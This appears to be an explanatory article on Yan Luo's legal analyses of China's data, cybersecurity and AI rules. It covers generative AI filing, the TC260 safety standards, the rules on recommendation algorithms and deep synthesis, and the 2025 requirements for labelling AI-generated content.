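# Yan Luo's legal analyses of China's data, cybersecurity and AI regulations

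## Yan Luo's work and the layers of Chinese technology law

Yan Luo is a partner at Covington & Burling, an American law firm, who advises companies on China's rules for data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since 2017 she has explained those rules in English, mostly on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy. China has no single AI law, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to work out its duties from several statutes, a larger number of agency rules and a growing set of technical standards, most of which appear first in Chinese. Luo's analyses are a guide to that material, written from the perspective of a lawyer for the companies it regulates.

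Luo worked in Washington and Brussels before she moved to Beijing. Covington's profile lists an internship in the international office of the US Federal Trade Commission and, in Brussels, work for major Chinese companies in trade, competition and procurement cases before European authorities. She became a partner in October 2019. By then she mainly helped international companies with China's cybersecurity rules, according to *Covington promotes data lawyer in Beijing* (Clark, 2019). Her clients are both foreign cloud, consumer and financial companies that need advice on China and Chinese technology companies that need advice on European and American privacy law.

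Most of Luo's published work takes the form of client alerts, short memos that a law firm sends to its clients, and usually posts publicly, soon after a new rule appears. Alerts are meant to help in-house lawyers and managers decide quickly whether a rule affects them, so they rarely cover every article of it. When China finished its rules on generative AI in July 2023, for example, the post on Inside Privacy set out to cover only the points most likely to affect a company's decision to develop or deploy a service. Because alerts come out within days or weeks of a rule, they also cannot cover how officials go on to enforce it. Luo signed most of her alerts with other lawyers, so the interpretations in them belong to the whole group.

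### Which rules bind

Three statutes underlie almost everything she writes about. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, governs network security and the companies that run networks. A revision in force since January 2026 added provisions on AI. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers all kinds of data from a national security standpoint and imposes stricter duties for "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), also of 2021, covers data about individuals and broadly resembles the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

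Several layers of more detailed rules sit beneath the statutes. Many are written by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party and state body that controls online content and leads on data and AI rules.

| Layer | Who issues it | Example | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | PIPL | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 | Yes |
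| Departmental rule, usually with "measures" or "provisions" in its title | The CAC and ministries, often jointly | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Standard for labelling AI-generated content, 2025 | Yes |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | Security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | Not by itself |
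| Guidance | Standards committees and agencies | Guidelines on tagging AI-generated content, 2023 | No |

Companies often need rules from several of these layers before they can act on a duty. Under the PIPL, an organisation that handles personal information above "a certain volume" must appoint a data protection officer and report that person's details to the CAC. The statute does not specify the volume. The CAC set it at one million individuals in measures on compliance audits released in February 2025, more than three years after the PIPL took effect. Companies did not have the details of how to file until the agency opened an online system for the reports in July 2025, as Luo and her co-authors explained on Inside Privacy.

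Rules also move from lower-ranking documents to higher-ranking ones. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published guidelines on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023. By March 2025, CAC measures and a mandatory standard covered labelling.

The distinction between binding and non-binding rules is less clear in practice than in the table. In October 2023 TC260 published draft security requirements for generative AI, under which services open to the public would undergo a security assessment against the committee's own standards. The standards have no legal force of their own, but the assessment does, so a company that lawfully ignores the standards could still fail it.

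English usage also makes the ranks harder to distinguish. Luo and her co-authors call CAC measures "regulation" or "implementing regulations" in the general English sense, although they are departmental rules, which rank below State Council regulations. The same mistake appears in translations. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) contains a proposal to lift the rules on algorithm registration from "administrative regulations" into higher-level law, but the Chinese original uses *guizhang*, departmental rules, which rank one layer below administrative regulations.

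### The February 2024 account of China's AI policy

The fullest general account Luo has co-written is an article on China for a Covington series on AI policy around the world, written with Wanyu Zhang, a trade lawyer in the firm's Washington office. The series editors describe its articles as "snapshots in time", and this one was already partly out of date when it came out in February 2024. Zhang and Luo give December 1, 2023 as the start date of a set of ethics rules, but a few paragraphs later they describe the same rules as "soon-to-be effective".

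Zhang and Luo describe a system in which the Communist Party sets the direction and the government follows, a practice known in China as "top-level design". By their count, two of three meetings of the Politburo, the party's leading body, between March and July 2023 led to directives that made the "safe" development of AI a national priority. They place four institutions below the party leadership and the State Council. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls online content and helps to write and enforce the data laws. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans innovation policy, funds research and has issued ethics guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy. The National Data Bureau, which the legislature approved in March 2023, sits inside the state planning agency and was due to take over some of the CAC's work on data infrastructure.

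These bodies both promote and restrain AI. The government's 2017 AI plan set a goal of an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers say the plan began a "go-go era" of heavy investment and very little regulation that lasted until early 2020. Zhang and Luo focus on computing power and training data. A national action plan of October 2023 aimed to raise computing capacity from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Beijing handed out vouchers to lower the price of computing, Shanghai set a target of more than 1,000 high-quality training datasets by 2025, and Shenzhen worked on a public platform for Chinese-language data. Those figures are now out of date. At the end of June 2026, AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier, according to a planning agency spokesman in the Hong Kong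 Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

According to Zhang and Luo, the government's restrictions are meant to limit access to information it considers sensitive or undesirable, guard against misinformation, and make companies obey the data laws. The government pursues these aims through three instruments.

- **Security assessment.** Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the security of the service. The TC260 draft filled in the detail, with criteria for training data, statistical baselines for tests and kinds of question that a model should refuse.
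- **Algorithm filing.** The same providers must register their algorithms with the government and disclose a good deal about how the service works.
- **Ethics review.** Under trial rules from the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other agencies, organisations that do AI research in "sensitive" fields must set up an ethics committee. Research on algorithms, models and systems that can sway public opinion needs a further review by outside experts.

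Assessment and filing apply to services that a company offers to the public. Ethics review also covers research, so a laboratory with no product may still fall under it. Its scope was unclear in early 2024 because the rules did not define "sensitive". Zhang and Luo list problems of this sort: a lack of guidance and precedent, overlapping and sometimes conflicting requirements, and gaps in the rules. They advise companies to take part in writing the standards and local rules that will fill those gaps.

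That advice assumes that people outside the party leadership can affect the text, so it doesn't fit well with a purely top-down picture. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy and wrote a Carnegie Endowment (2023) paper on these regulations, has argued at length that academics, mid-level bureaucrats, journalists and companies all shaped the rules. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's worry about losing control of the news, but they also protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Those protections followed a Chinese magazine's exposé on food-delivery drivers. The technology company Tencent was already using the term "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for deepfakes before the CAC adopted it for its rules on synthetic media.

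The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Party leaders can decide that AI must be "safe" while much of the detail, such as what a provider has to file, is decided lower down. The history of the generative AI rules supports Sheehan here. Between the draft of April 2023 and the final version of July, the agencies dropped a ban on profiling users, a duty to verify users' real names and a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it had produced illegal content. These were large changes, and the agencies held a public consultation in that period, but the published texts do not show whose arguments persuaded them. On a top-down reading, a company should watch the Politburo, while on Sheehan's it should also read the law journals and respond to consultations.

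### China and its neighbours

In April 2024 Luo compared China's AI rules with those in the rest of the Asia-Pacific, and a journal version followed, co-written with her colleague Xuezi Dan. Luo and Dan observe in *Navigating Artificial Intelligence rules in the Asia Pacific region* that many governments had issued non-binding guidelines on good practice. China already had binding rules for particular technologies, while South Korea and Taiwan were considering general AI laws. Others kept to voluntary guidance, including Singapore, whose approach the law firm Ashurst sums up as "a soft touch".

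Several of these places have since passed general AI laws ahead of China. South Korea's parliament passed one in December 2024. Japan, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, followed in May 2025, and Vietnam and Taiwan did so in December 2025. The South Korean and Vietnamese laws took effect in 2026. But a general AI law may impose few duties on companies. Japan's contains no penalties, and Taiwan's mostly states principles for government agencies to work out. In 2024, China already had detailed duties but no general law to hold them together.

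### The missing AI law

Zhang and Luo expected that to change. In June 2023 the government had announced plans for a comprehensive AI law, and they thought this law would gather the existing rules into one framework after several ministries worked on it, the State Council reviewed it and the legislature approved it. They noted that the timeline was uncertain. Sheehan likewise wrote in 2023 that China was laying the groundwork for a "capstone" law, and *Forum* (2023), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, discussed an expert draft that August.

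As of early November 2026, China had no national statute devoted to AI, Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The day before the report, an official of the planning agency had promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation.

Such promises have been frequent. In his March 2026 report to the legislature, its chairman, Zhao Leji, named several laws that it would write that year, including one on cross-border corruption and one on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. On AI he promised only more research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The Standing Committee adopted the corruption and public-interest lawsuit laws on November 6. At the same meeting, it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The legislature's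 plan for 2026, quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), is also cautious about AI legislation. The bodies concerned are to research and draft it, and the legislature will review a text as circumstances allow.

Zhang and Luo were right that a law was planned, and it still is, but after more than three years no statute has been enacted. Their idea that the law would bring all the rules together also looks less certain now, because the planning official spoke of both comprehensive legislation and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. A company could have to follow a general AI law in addition to most of the present layers.

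Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the slow pace in the Legal Daily interview. He argued that narrow rules can fit widely different industries, while a general law written too early would end up as empty principles. He would wait until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how businesses use it and how the present rules work in practice. His argument has some force because the agencies have been able to revise their rules quickly. But algorithm filing and security assessment, the two procedures that burden providers most before launch, still rest on departmental rules. Zhi partly concedes this drawback and wants to raise them to a higher rank in due course to give them more authority.

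## Deciding whether an AI service is covered and must be filed

Luo and Dan (2023), in *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*, work out which of China's AI rules apply to a product by starting from the company's business model, meaning where it develops a service and where it sells it. Their guide appeared on August 18, 2023, three days after China's interim measures on generative AI (the Generative AI Measures) took effect.

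Under the model that Luo and Dan call "in China, for China", a company develops a service in China to meet Chinese requirements and sells it mostly there. The Generative AI Measures clearly apply to such a service, and they impose a heavy burden. Officials may inspect the service, and the company must then explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how its algorithm works.

"Outside China, for China" means bringing a service developed abroad to Chinese customers, through a Chinese or a foreign entity. Most of the uncertainty in the guide concerns this arrangement. Chinese app stores had removed a number of generative AI apps over regulatory concerns, and many of those apps ran on foreign services. Yet leading Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to Chinese developers to build apps on. Luo and Dan expected the uncertainty to last "for a while".

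The Generative AI Measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they should not apply to a company that works "in China for the world", developing in China and selling worldwide, if it keeps the service away from the Chinese public. Its legal risk lies more in exporting technology and data. China already restricted exports of some AI interface and personalised recommendation technologies, though not of generative AI specifically, and new data-transfer rules were likely to make it harder to train models abroad on Chinese data. Luo and Dan thought that other countries' rules could cause more trouble than China's for trade in the models themselves.

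### Companies that only supply technology

Many AI companies license a model to other businesses and have no users of their own. China's three main AI rules treat these suppliers differently.

The Algorithm Provisions, in force since March 2022, cover companies that use algorithms to run internet information services. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches or make dispatch decisions, such as assigning delivery orders. The Provisions do not expressly mention companies that develop algorithms and sell or license them to others. In a post on Inside Privacy in early 2022, Luo and her co-authors left open whether officials would apply the rules to such a company, and whether it could divide the duties with its customers by contract.

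The CAC avoided that gap in its January 2022 draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which deal with synthetic text, images, audio and video. The draft counted companies that give technical support to a deep synthesis service as providers. The final version, in force since January 2023, defines technical supporters separately, but both they and providers must still file their algorithms when a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

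The Generative AI Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another company's model. In the Inside Privacy post *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023) took this to mean that a model's developer and the company that offers it to Chinese consumers could both fall under the Measures if the public in China uses the technology.

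The Measures do not specify how the two companies should divide the work. Luo and her co-authors read Article 9 as requiring the supplier to sign a service agreement with the company that deploys its service and to set out each side's rights and obligations. They found no further guidance on the agreement's contents. The companies can divide the tasks themselves, but in 2023 it was unclear whether a regulator would respect the division.

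### "To the public", internal use and foreign services

The Generative AI Measures apply only to services offered "to the public", a phrase they do not define. Luo and Dan were unsure whether it covered only services offered directly to consumers, and they expected officials to decide case by case. For example, a company that sells a writing assistant to Chinese banks cannot tell from the text whether the banks' employees count as the public.

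Lawyers now read the phrase broadly. DLA Piper describes the interpretation as "very wide". Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, says that a system may count as targeting the Chinese market if people in China can easily use it without restrictions such as IP blocks or phone number checks, even if the model, data and computers are all abroad. On this reading, a foreign company that wants to stay outside the rules should block users in China, because leaving China off its list of supported markets may not be enough.

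Luo, Dan and Ponder also note an exclusion for enterprises, research institutions and other public institutions that develop or use generative AI, but their summary makes it sound broader than it is. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the excluded research and development as "not publicly accessible". A bank can use the exclusion to offer a chatbot to its staff, but not to its customers. Luo and her co-authors warn that even the exception for internal use could become unclear if officials define the public broadly.

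Article 20, the important provision for foreign services, allows regulators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against services from abroad that break Chinese rules. Luo and her co-authors note that the Measures do not expressly forbid Chinese companies or consumers from using foreign services. They also argue that Article 20 does not give Chinese regulators authority over the foreign provider itself, such as the power to audit it. But regulators can block access, and a provider that wants to stay in the market may comply for that reason alone.

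Duan, by contrast, says that any generative AI service offered to the public in China must comply with Chinese law, wherever it runs. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Duan describes who has to follow the rules, while Luo and her co-authors focus mostly on what regulators can do to a company with no presence in China.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a first draft of the Generative AI Measures on April 11, 2023, and the final text on July 13. The biggest change concerned services "with the attributes of public opinion or the capacity for social mobilization" (public-opinion services).

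| Point | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Development and use of generative AI offered to the public in China | Offering generative AI services to the public in China |
| Content | Text, pictures, audio, video and code | Text, pictures, audio, video and other content |
| Security assessment before launch | All services for the public | Public-opinion services only |
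| Algorithm filing | All providers | Public-opinion services only |
| Users' real identities | Provider must ask for them | No such duty |
| Illegal output | Model fix within three months | Model fix, no fixed deadline |
| User profiling | Banned | No express ban |
| Foreign services | Unclear | Regulators may act against services that break the rules |

Some of these changes helped companies less than the table might imply. The final Measures do not require providers to verify users' identities, but the Deep Synthesis Provisions do, and they already covered services that generate text or images. A chatbot provider therefore still had to check its users by phone number, identity card or a similar method. The final definition of generative AI no longer mentions "code", but its list of content types ends with "other content" in DLA Piper's translation, so the deletion is weak evidence that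 coding assistants are exempt.

The July rules made a real concession by requiring a security assessment only for public-opinion services. The draft that Luo and her co-authors described in April would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering a service to the public.

The agencies did not clarify in the July text who "the public" was, although Luo's April post on Inside Privacy had asked whether the term meant only consumers or also business customers. Luo and her co-authors wrote that several provisions remained vague, "potentially by design", and left room for later guidance. They offered no evidence that the vagueness was intentional, and seven agencies working quickly on a new technology could have produced it by accident or compromise. Still, the agencies left this phrase alone while rewriting much of the draft in three months, and vague wording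 suits a regulator that wants to see how a market develops before it commits itself.

### Launch assessment and algorithm filing

Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers of public-opinion services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, but the Measures do not list which services qualify. Luo, Dan and Ponder looked to older Chinese rules, which cover services that give the public a channel to express opinions or can mobilise people for a specific action. Their examples are forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos and webcasts.

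A chatbot fits this list badly because its users usually talk only to the machine, not to one another as they would in a forum. But one chatbot can give millions of people similar answers about politics or a protest, which is close to what the older rules were meant to control. Luo and Dan called the category "broadly defined" in August 2023, and a company would take a considerable risk by assuming that a general consumer chatbot fell outside it.

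This launch assessment follows a procedure that the CAC created in 2018 for forums, live streaming and similar services. The company assesses, or hires a third party to assess, how it verifies users' identities, protects personal information and reviews content. For the algorithm filing, the company submits its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report on the algorithm, among other things.

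These procedures specify which subjects a company should examine but not what result is good enough. TC260 provided those criteria in the October 2023 draft that Zhang and Luo discussed.

The draft lists 31 safety risks. Geopolitechs, in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, explains that they fall into five categories and apply to both training data and output. If illegal or inappropriate material made up more than 5% of a data source, the company would have to blacklist the whole source. For other tests the committee used a sampling pass rate. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks:

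pass rate = (samples with none of the 31 risks ÷ all samples) × 100%

If a tester finds at least one risk in 30 of 1,000 samples, the pass rate is 97%. A sample with five risks counts the same as a sample with one, so the pass rate measures how often problems occur but not how serious they are.

TC260 released the final version, TC260-003, in early 2024. It added a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That matters to anyone who builds on foreign chips or software. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, says providers must assess their services against TC260-003 when filing an algorithm and submit the assessment report to the authorities.

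TC260 chose to issue a technical document because that was quicker than a formal standard, which needs an open call for drafters. None of the main drafters was a European company. Foreign companies could ask the drafters questions in closed-door sessions and email comments, but SESEC says the sessions did not take formal comments. Foreign companies could not yet easily follow Zhang and Luo's advice to help write the standards. TC260 did call for drafters when it began turning the document into a national standard.

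That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended one and took effect on November 1, 2025. Duan says it refines TC260-003 and adds provisions on models that run on a user's device, on refusing inappropriate questions and on regularly updating the bank of test questions. He also says authorities refer to such documents when they judge a service's safety in a filing. A provider that departs from the standard should be ready to explain why.

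### Filing in 2026

Luo's 2023 posts describe the launch assessment together with an algorithm filing. Generative AI has since gained its own filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, call the result "dual filing". In their example, a company whose product has a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm makes a generative AI filing for the model and an algorithm filing for the other two. They also say that generative algorithms need an algorithm filing, which is not quite consistent with the example, so a cautious company would plan for both filings.

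According to Yin and colleagues, the two filings together cover risk management, data protection, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, tests of accuracy and security, and content moderation.

Regulators have also partly settled how duties are divided between a model supplier and an app that uses its model. Providers apply through their local cyberspace office. The supplier completes its filing with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), while an app that directly calls a filed model through an API registers with the local office. Once the app is live, it must show users which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and number. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of October 31, 2026.

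At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registered apps more than doubled in ten months, while filed services grew by about two-thirds. More companies seem to be building on models that someone else has already taken through the national procedure. The totals count only successful applications, so they don't show how many applicants failed or gave up, or how long successful ones waited.

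Companies that skip filing run a growing risk. Yin and colleagues say the CAC may take down an unfiled service, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those that had not been filed. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That figure includes other offences, such as missing labels and false information.

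### A foreign model in an office and in a consumer app

Suppose an American software company lets employees in its Shanghai office draft emails and summarise documents with a model that runs on servers abroad. No member of the public uses the model, so the Generative AI Measures should not apply, although China's data laws still cover any personal information the employees type in. Whether the Measures apply becomes less certain if the company gives distributors or customers access.

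The company then sells API access to a Chinese start-up, which uses the model in a chat app for consumers. The start-up is a provider because it offers a service to the public. The American company is probably one too, because the definition includes services offered through an API. It may also count as a technical supporter under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, with its own duty to file an algorithm. If the app recommends or ranks posts, the start-up also has to consider the Algorithm Provisions.

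If officials treat the app as a public-opinion service, the start-up cannot register it with the local office until the foreign model has gone through filing, because that route is for apps that call a filed model. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously when they rely on foreign online services or overseas infrastructure. Such services lie outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls that China requires.

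The start-up would find it easier to replace the American model with a Chinese one that already has a filing. No article of the Generative AI Measures bans the foreign model, but for a small company the filing system can have much the same effect as a ban. Being a foreign brand does not itself disqualify a service. Apple completed filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple's filing is little evidence of how foreign models are treated, since a foreign company can run its service on a Chinese model.

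### Rules added in 2026

A company that checks only the three older rules will now miss some duties. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that the Generative AI Measures and their predecessors gave little guidance on ethics, autonomous agents or companion chatbots. In 2026 the government issued rules or guidance on all three.

The most important rules for filing are the interim measures on human-like AI services (also translated as "anthropomorphic" or "humanised"), in force since July 15. They cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. Ordinary customer service bots are not covered, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial cyberspace office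 before launch. They must do so again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, Latham & Watkins adds. These thresholds are much easier to apply than the public-opinion test. One human-like service was among the 133 generative AI services that completed filing in September and October.

China now has trial measures for AI ethics review, which Latham & Watkins dates to March 20 and DLA Piper to April 3. The measures again combine internal committees with outside experts for some high-risk projects. In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In July, TC260 issued security guidance that recommends agents built on filed models. Measures on digital virtual humans, published in April, were still in draft in August.

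Luo does not appear to have published an analysis of any of these rules. In late July 2026, the newest post on her Inside Privacy author page was *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, from late 2025. The post predicts that more specific regulations or technical standards will follow the amended law's new provisions on AI. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, which Luo published in 2026, covers the enforcement of existing data laws.

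## Running the service: user choice, moderation and labels

A provider still has duties after it files a service and opens it to the public. The Algorithm Provisions deal mostly with what users see and what they can switch off, while the Deep Synthesis Provisions deal mostly with synthetic faces and voices. The Generative AI Measures make the provider responsible for what its model produces. All three also require labels on AI-generated content, and detailed labeling rules have applied in China since September 2025.

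### Recommendation algorithms

In their early 2022 post on Inside Privacy, Luo and her co-authors described the duties the Algorithm Provisions place on a running service. Article 17 gives users the most direct control. A video app, for example, must offer either recommendations that ignore a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the app uses to describe them, such as "new parent". If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, the company must give that person an explanation.

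Some companies added the switches quickly. In 2022 a writer for Caixin found them in the settings of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, a shopping app. The presence of a switch does not show how many people use it, or whether the company stops building profiles of those who do.

Under Article 16, companies must tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. A general description seems to be enough, since the provision does not mention source code.

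The Provisions also bar companies from using algorithms to create fake accounts or likes, or to manipulate search results and trending lists to influence public opinion. Companies may not design models that lead users into addiction or overspending. But Article 11 requires them to give prominence to content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups, so platforms may still steer users toward officially favored content, and in those places must.

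The final text was weaker than the 2021 draft on discrimination. The draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version omitted that phrase, according to the notes to a translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. For breaches of most of the duties above, regulators can warn the company and order it to correct the problem where no other law sets a penalty. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and temporarily stop it from posting new content. That suspension could cost a large platform far more than the fine.

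Luo and her co-authors compared these rules with EU law, which at the time had no comprehensive rules on recommendation algorithms. The GDPR's general requirements applied to personal data. A 2019 regulation required online marketplaces and search engines to explain the main factors in their rankings, but marketplaces had to give that explanation to the businesses selling through them. Luo and her co-authors expected the Digital Services Act, then a proposal, to require more transparency from very large platforms.

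The EU adopted that act in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It reaches further than the post predicted. All online platforms except those run by small firms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services as well. China's opt-out is broader in that it applies to services of any size. The EU act does not require services to promote mainstream values, as China's rules do.

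### Faces, voices and real names

The same 2022 post covered the deep synthesis rules only in their January draft form. The final Deep Synthesis Provisions, released that November, differ on several points.

Under both versions, a provider whose tools edit faces or voices must prompt users to inform the person being edited and get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this specific use. Luo and her co-authors shortened this to a duty to "obtain separate consent", which sounds as if the provider had to contact the person itself. In the Chinese text of the draft, the user has to do this.

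The draft applied this duty only to tools for "significant" editing, according to Creemers's translation (*Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2022). The final text drops that word, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). Both versions give the same duty to a company that supplies only the face-editing model.

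Both the draft and the final text require providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish. The final text adds a list of acceptable verification methods, including the state's online identity service. It also adds a ban on anyone using technical means to delete, alter or hide a deep synthesis label. The agencies removed the draft's range of fines, which matched the range in the Algorithm Provisions. The final text instead relies on other laws for penalties and calls for heavier ones when a breach has serious consequences.

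### Responsibility for what the model produces

Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures gives providers the responsibilities of "content producers". A chatbot provider is therefore responsible for the model's text as its producer, even when a user's prompt led to it, whereas a social platform mostly hosts what other people write.

According to Luo, Dan and Ponder's July 2023 post on Inside Privacy, a provider that identifies illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and take it down. The provider must then fix the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report it to regulators. If a user gets a chatbot to write a convincing but false news report of a factory explosion, for example, the provider must delete the report and try to prevent similar output. The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require providers to counter the rumour if the report spreads,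 and to act against users who produce illegal material, with measures ranging from warnings to account closure.

Luo and her co-authors note that neither the Measures nor other Chinese regulations clearly define "illegal content". Because providers are responsible for such content, the lack of a clear definition gives them good reason to make their models refuse doubtful requests.

A national standard on customer service took effect in September 2026, according to *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The standard extends responsibility for output to commercial promises, so a business cannot refuse to honour a promise simply by claiming that its chatbot does not speak for the company.

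The 2025 labelling measures require a provider's user agreement to explain how the provider labels content and to tell users to read the labelling rules. Article 15 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to have a complaints channel, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions require them to publish the complaints procedure and the time limits for a reply. Users can also ask for copies, correction or deletion of their personal information.

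Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections. They must explain their training data and algorithm, disclose the rules workers followed when annotating the data, and give officials technical help. A company that did not keep such records during development may struggle to produce them later, so it has to prepare for an inspection well before launch.

Luo, Dan and Ponder describe the penalties as in line with the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL. A provider therefore cannot tell from the Measures alone what penalties it faces. The penalty for a harmful answer may depend on whether regulators treat it as a content, security or privacy violation.

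### From the 2023 guideline to the 2025 labelling rules

China first required labels on some synthetic audio and video in rules from 2019. Those rules required "prominent" labels but set no technical standard for prominence, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). TC260 gave the first detailed labeling instructions for generative AI in its guideline of August 25, 2023, which Luo explained on Inside Privacy (2023).

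The guideline covered visible labels and hidden watermarks that only software can detect. Images and videos needed text such as "Generated by AI", preferably in a corner, that filled at least 0.3% of the picture or was at least 20 pixels high. Providers also had to embed a hidden watermark containing their name. Software had to be able to recover the whole watermark from any 5 seconds of video or 10 seconds of audio, so that even a short clip could be traced to its provider. Any crop of an image had to contain the full watermark if it kept more than half the picture and measured at least 384 by 384 pixels.

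These were recommendations. The binding rules came in March 2025, when the CAC and three other agencies issued labelling measures together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both have been in force since September 1, 2025. In her post on Inside Privacy (2025), Luo describes two kinds of label:

- **Explicit labels** are marks that users can see or hear. A provider must add them when AI content could confuse or mislead the public.
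- **Implicit labels** are entries in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. They give details such as the provider's name and a content number.

The condition about misleading the public covers a wide range of services. The standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, writing tools and generators of images, music and video, according to Geopolitechs' full translation, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Implicit labels do not depend on this condition.

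| Point | August 2023 guideline | Rules since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Text on images and video | 0.3% of the picture or 20 pixels high | Height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Visible label in video | Preferably in a corner | At an edge or corner from the opening frame, for at least 2 seconds |
| Watermark inside the content | Yes, for images, audio and video | Optional |
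| Metadata | Provider, time, content number | AI status, provider, latest platform, content numbers from both |

The new size rule is much stricter for most videos. An upright phone video often measures 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, so the minimum text height is

0.05 × 1,080 = 54 pixels,

or nearly three times the 20 pixels in the guideline. Audio needs a spoken notice or a short rhythm, the Morse code for "AI". Text can carry a small raised "AI" instead of a full phrase.

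The hidden mark became weaker, however, because metadata can be lost without changing how the video looks, whereas a watermark is part of the content. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, defended the choice of metadata in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). He acknowledged that the industry sees watermarks as robust, but argued that many small and medium-sized sites lack the skills to use them. To save platforms money, the metadata also records only the latest platform to distribute a file, not the whole chain.

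Article 9 of the labelling measures lets a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The metadata must stay in the file. The provider must also keep logs for at least six months, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

In July 2023, Luo, Dan and Ponder expected later guidance to clarify the vague parts of the Generative AI Measures. On labelling, that guidance largely took the form of technical standards, a form they had not predicted, starting with TC260's guideline six weeks later. TC260 has also issued six practice guidelines to support the 2025 measures, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*. *China*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, lists two more generative AI standards,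 on data annotation and training data, that took effect in November 2025 alongside the one on service security. Since September 2026, AI-made micro-dramas (serials with very short episodes) have needed a notice in every episode.

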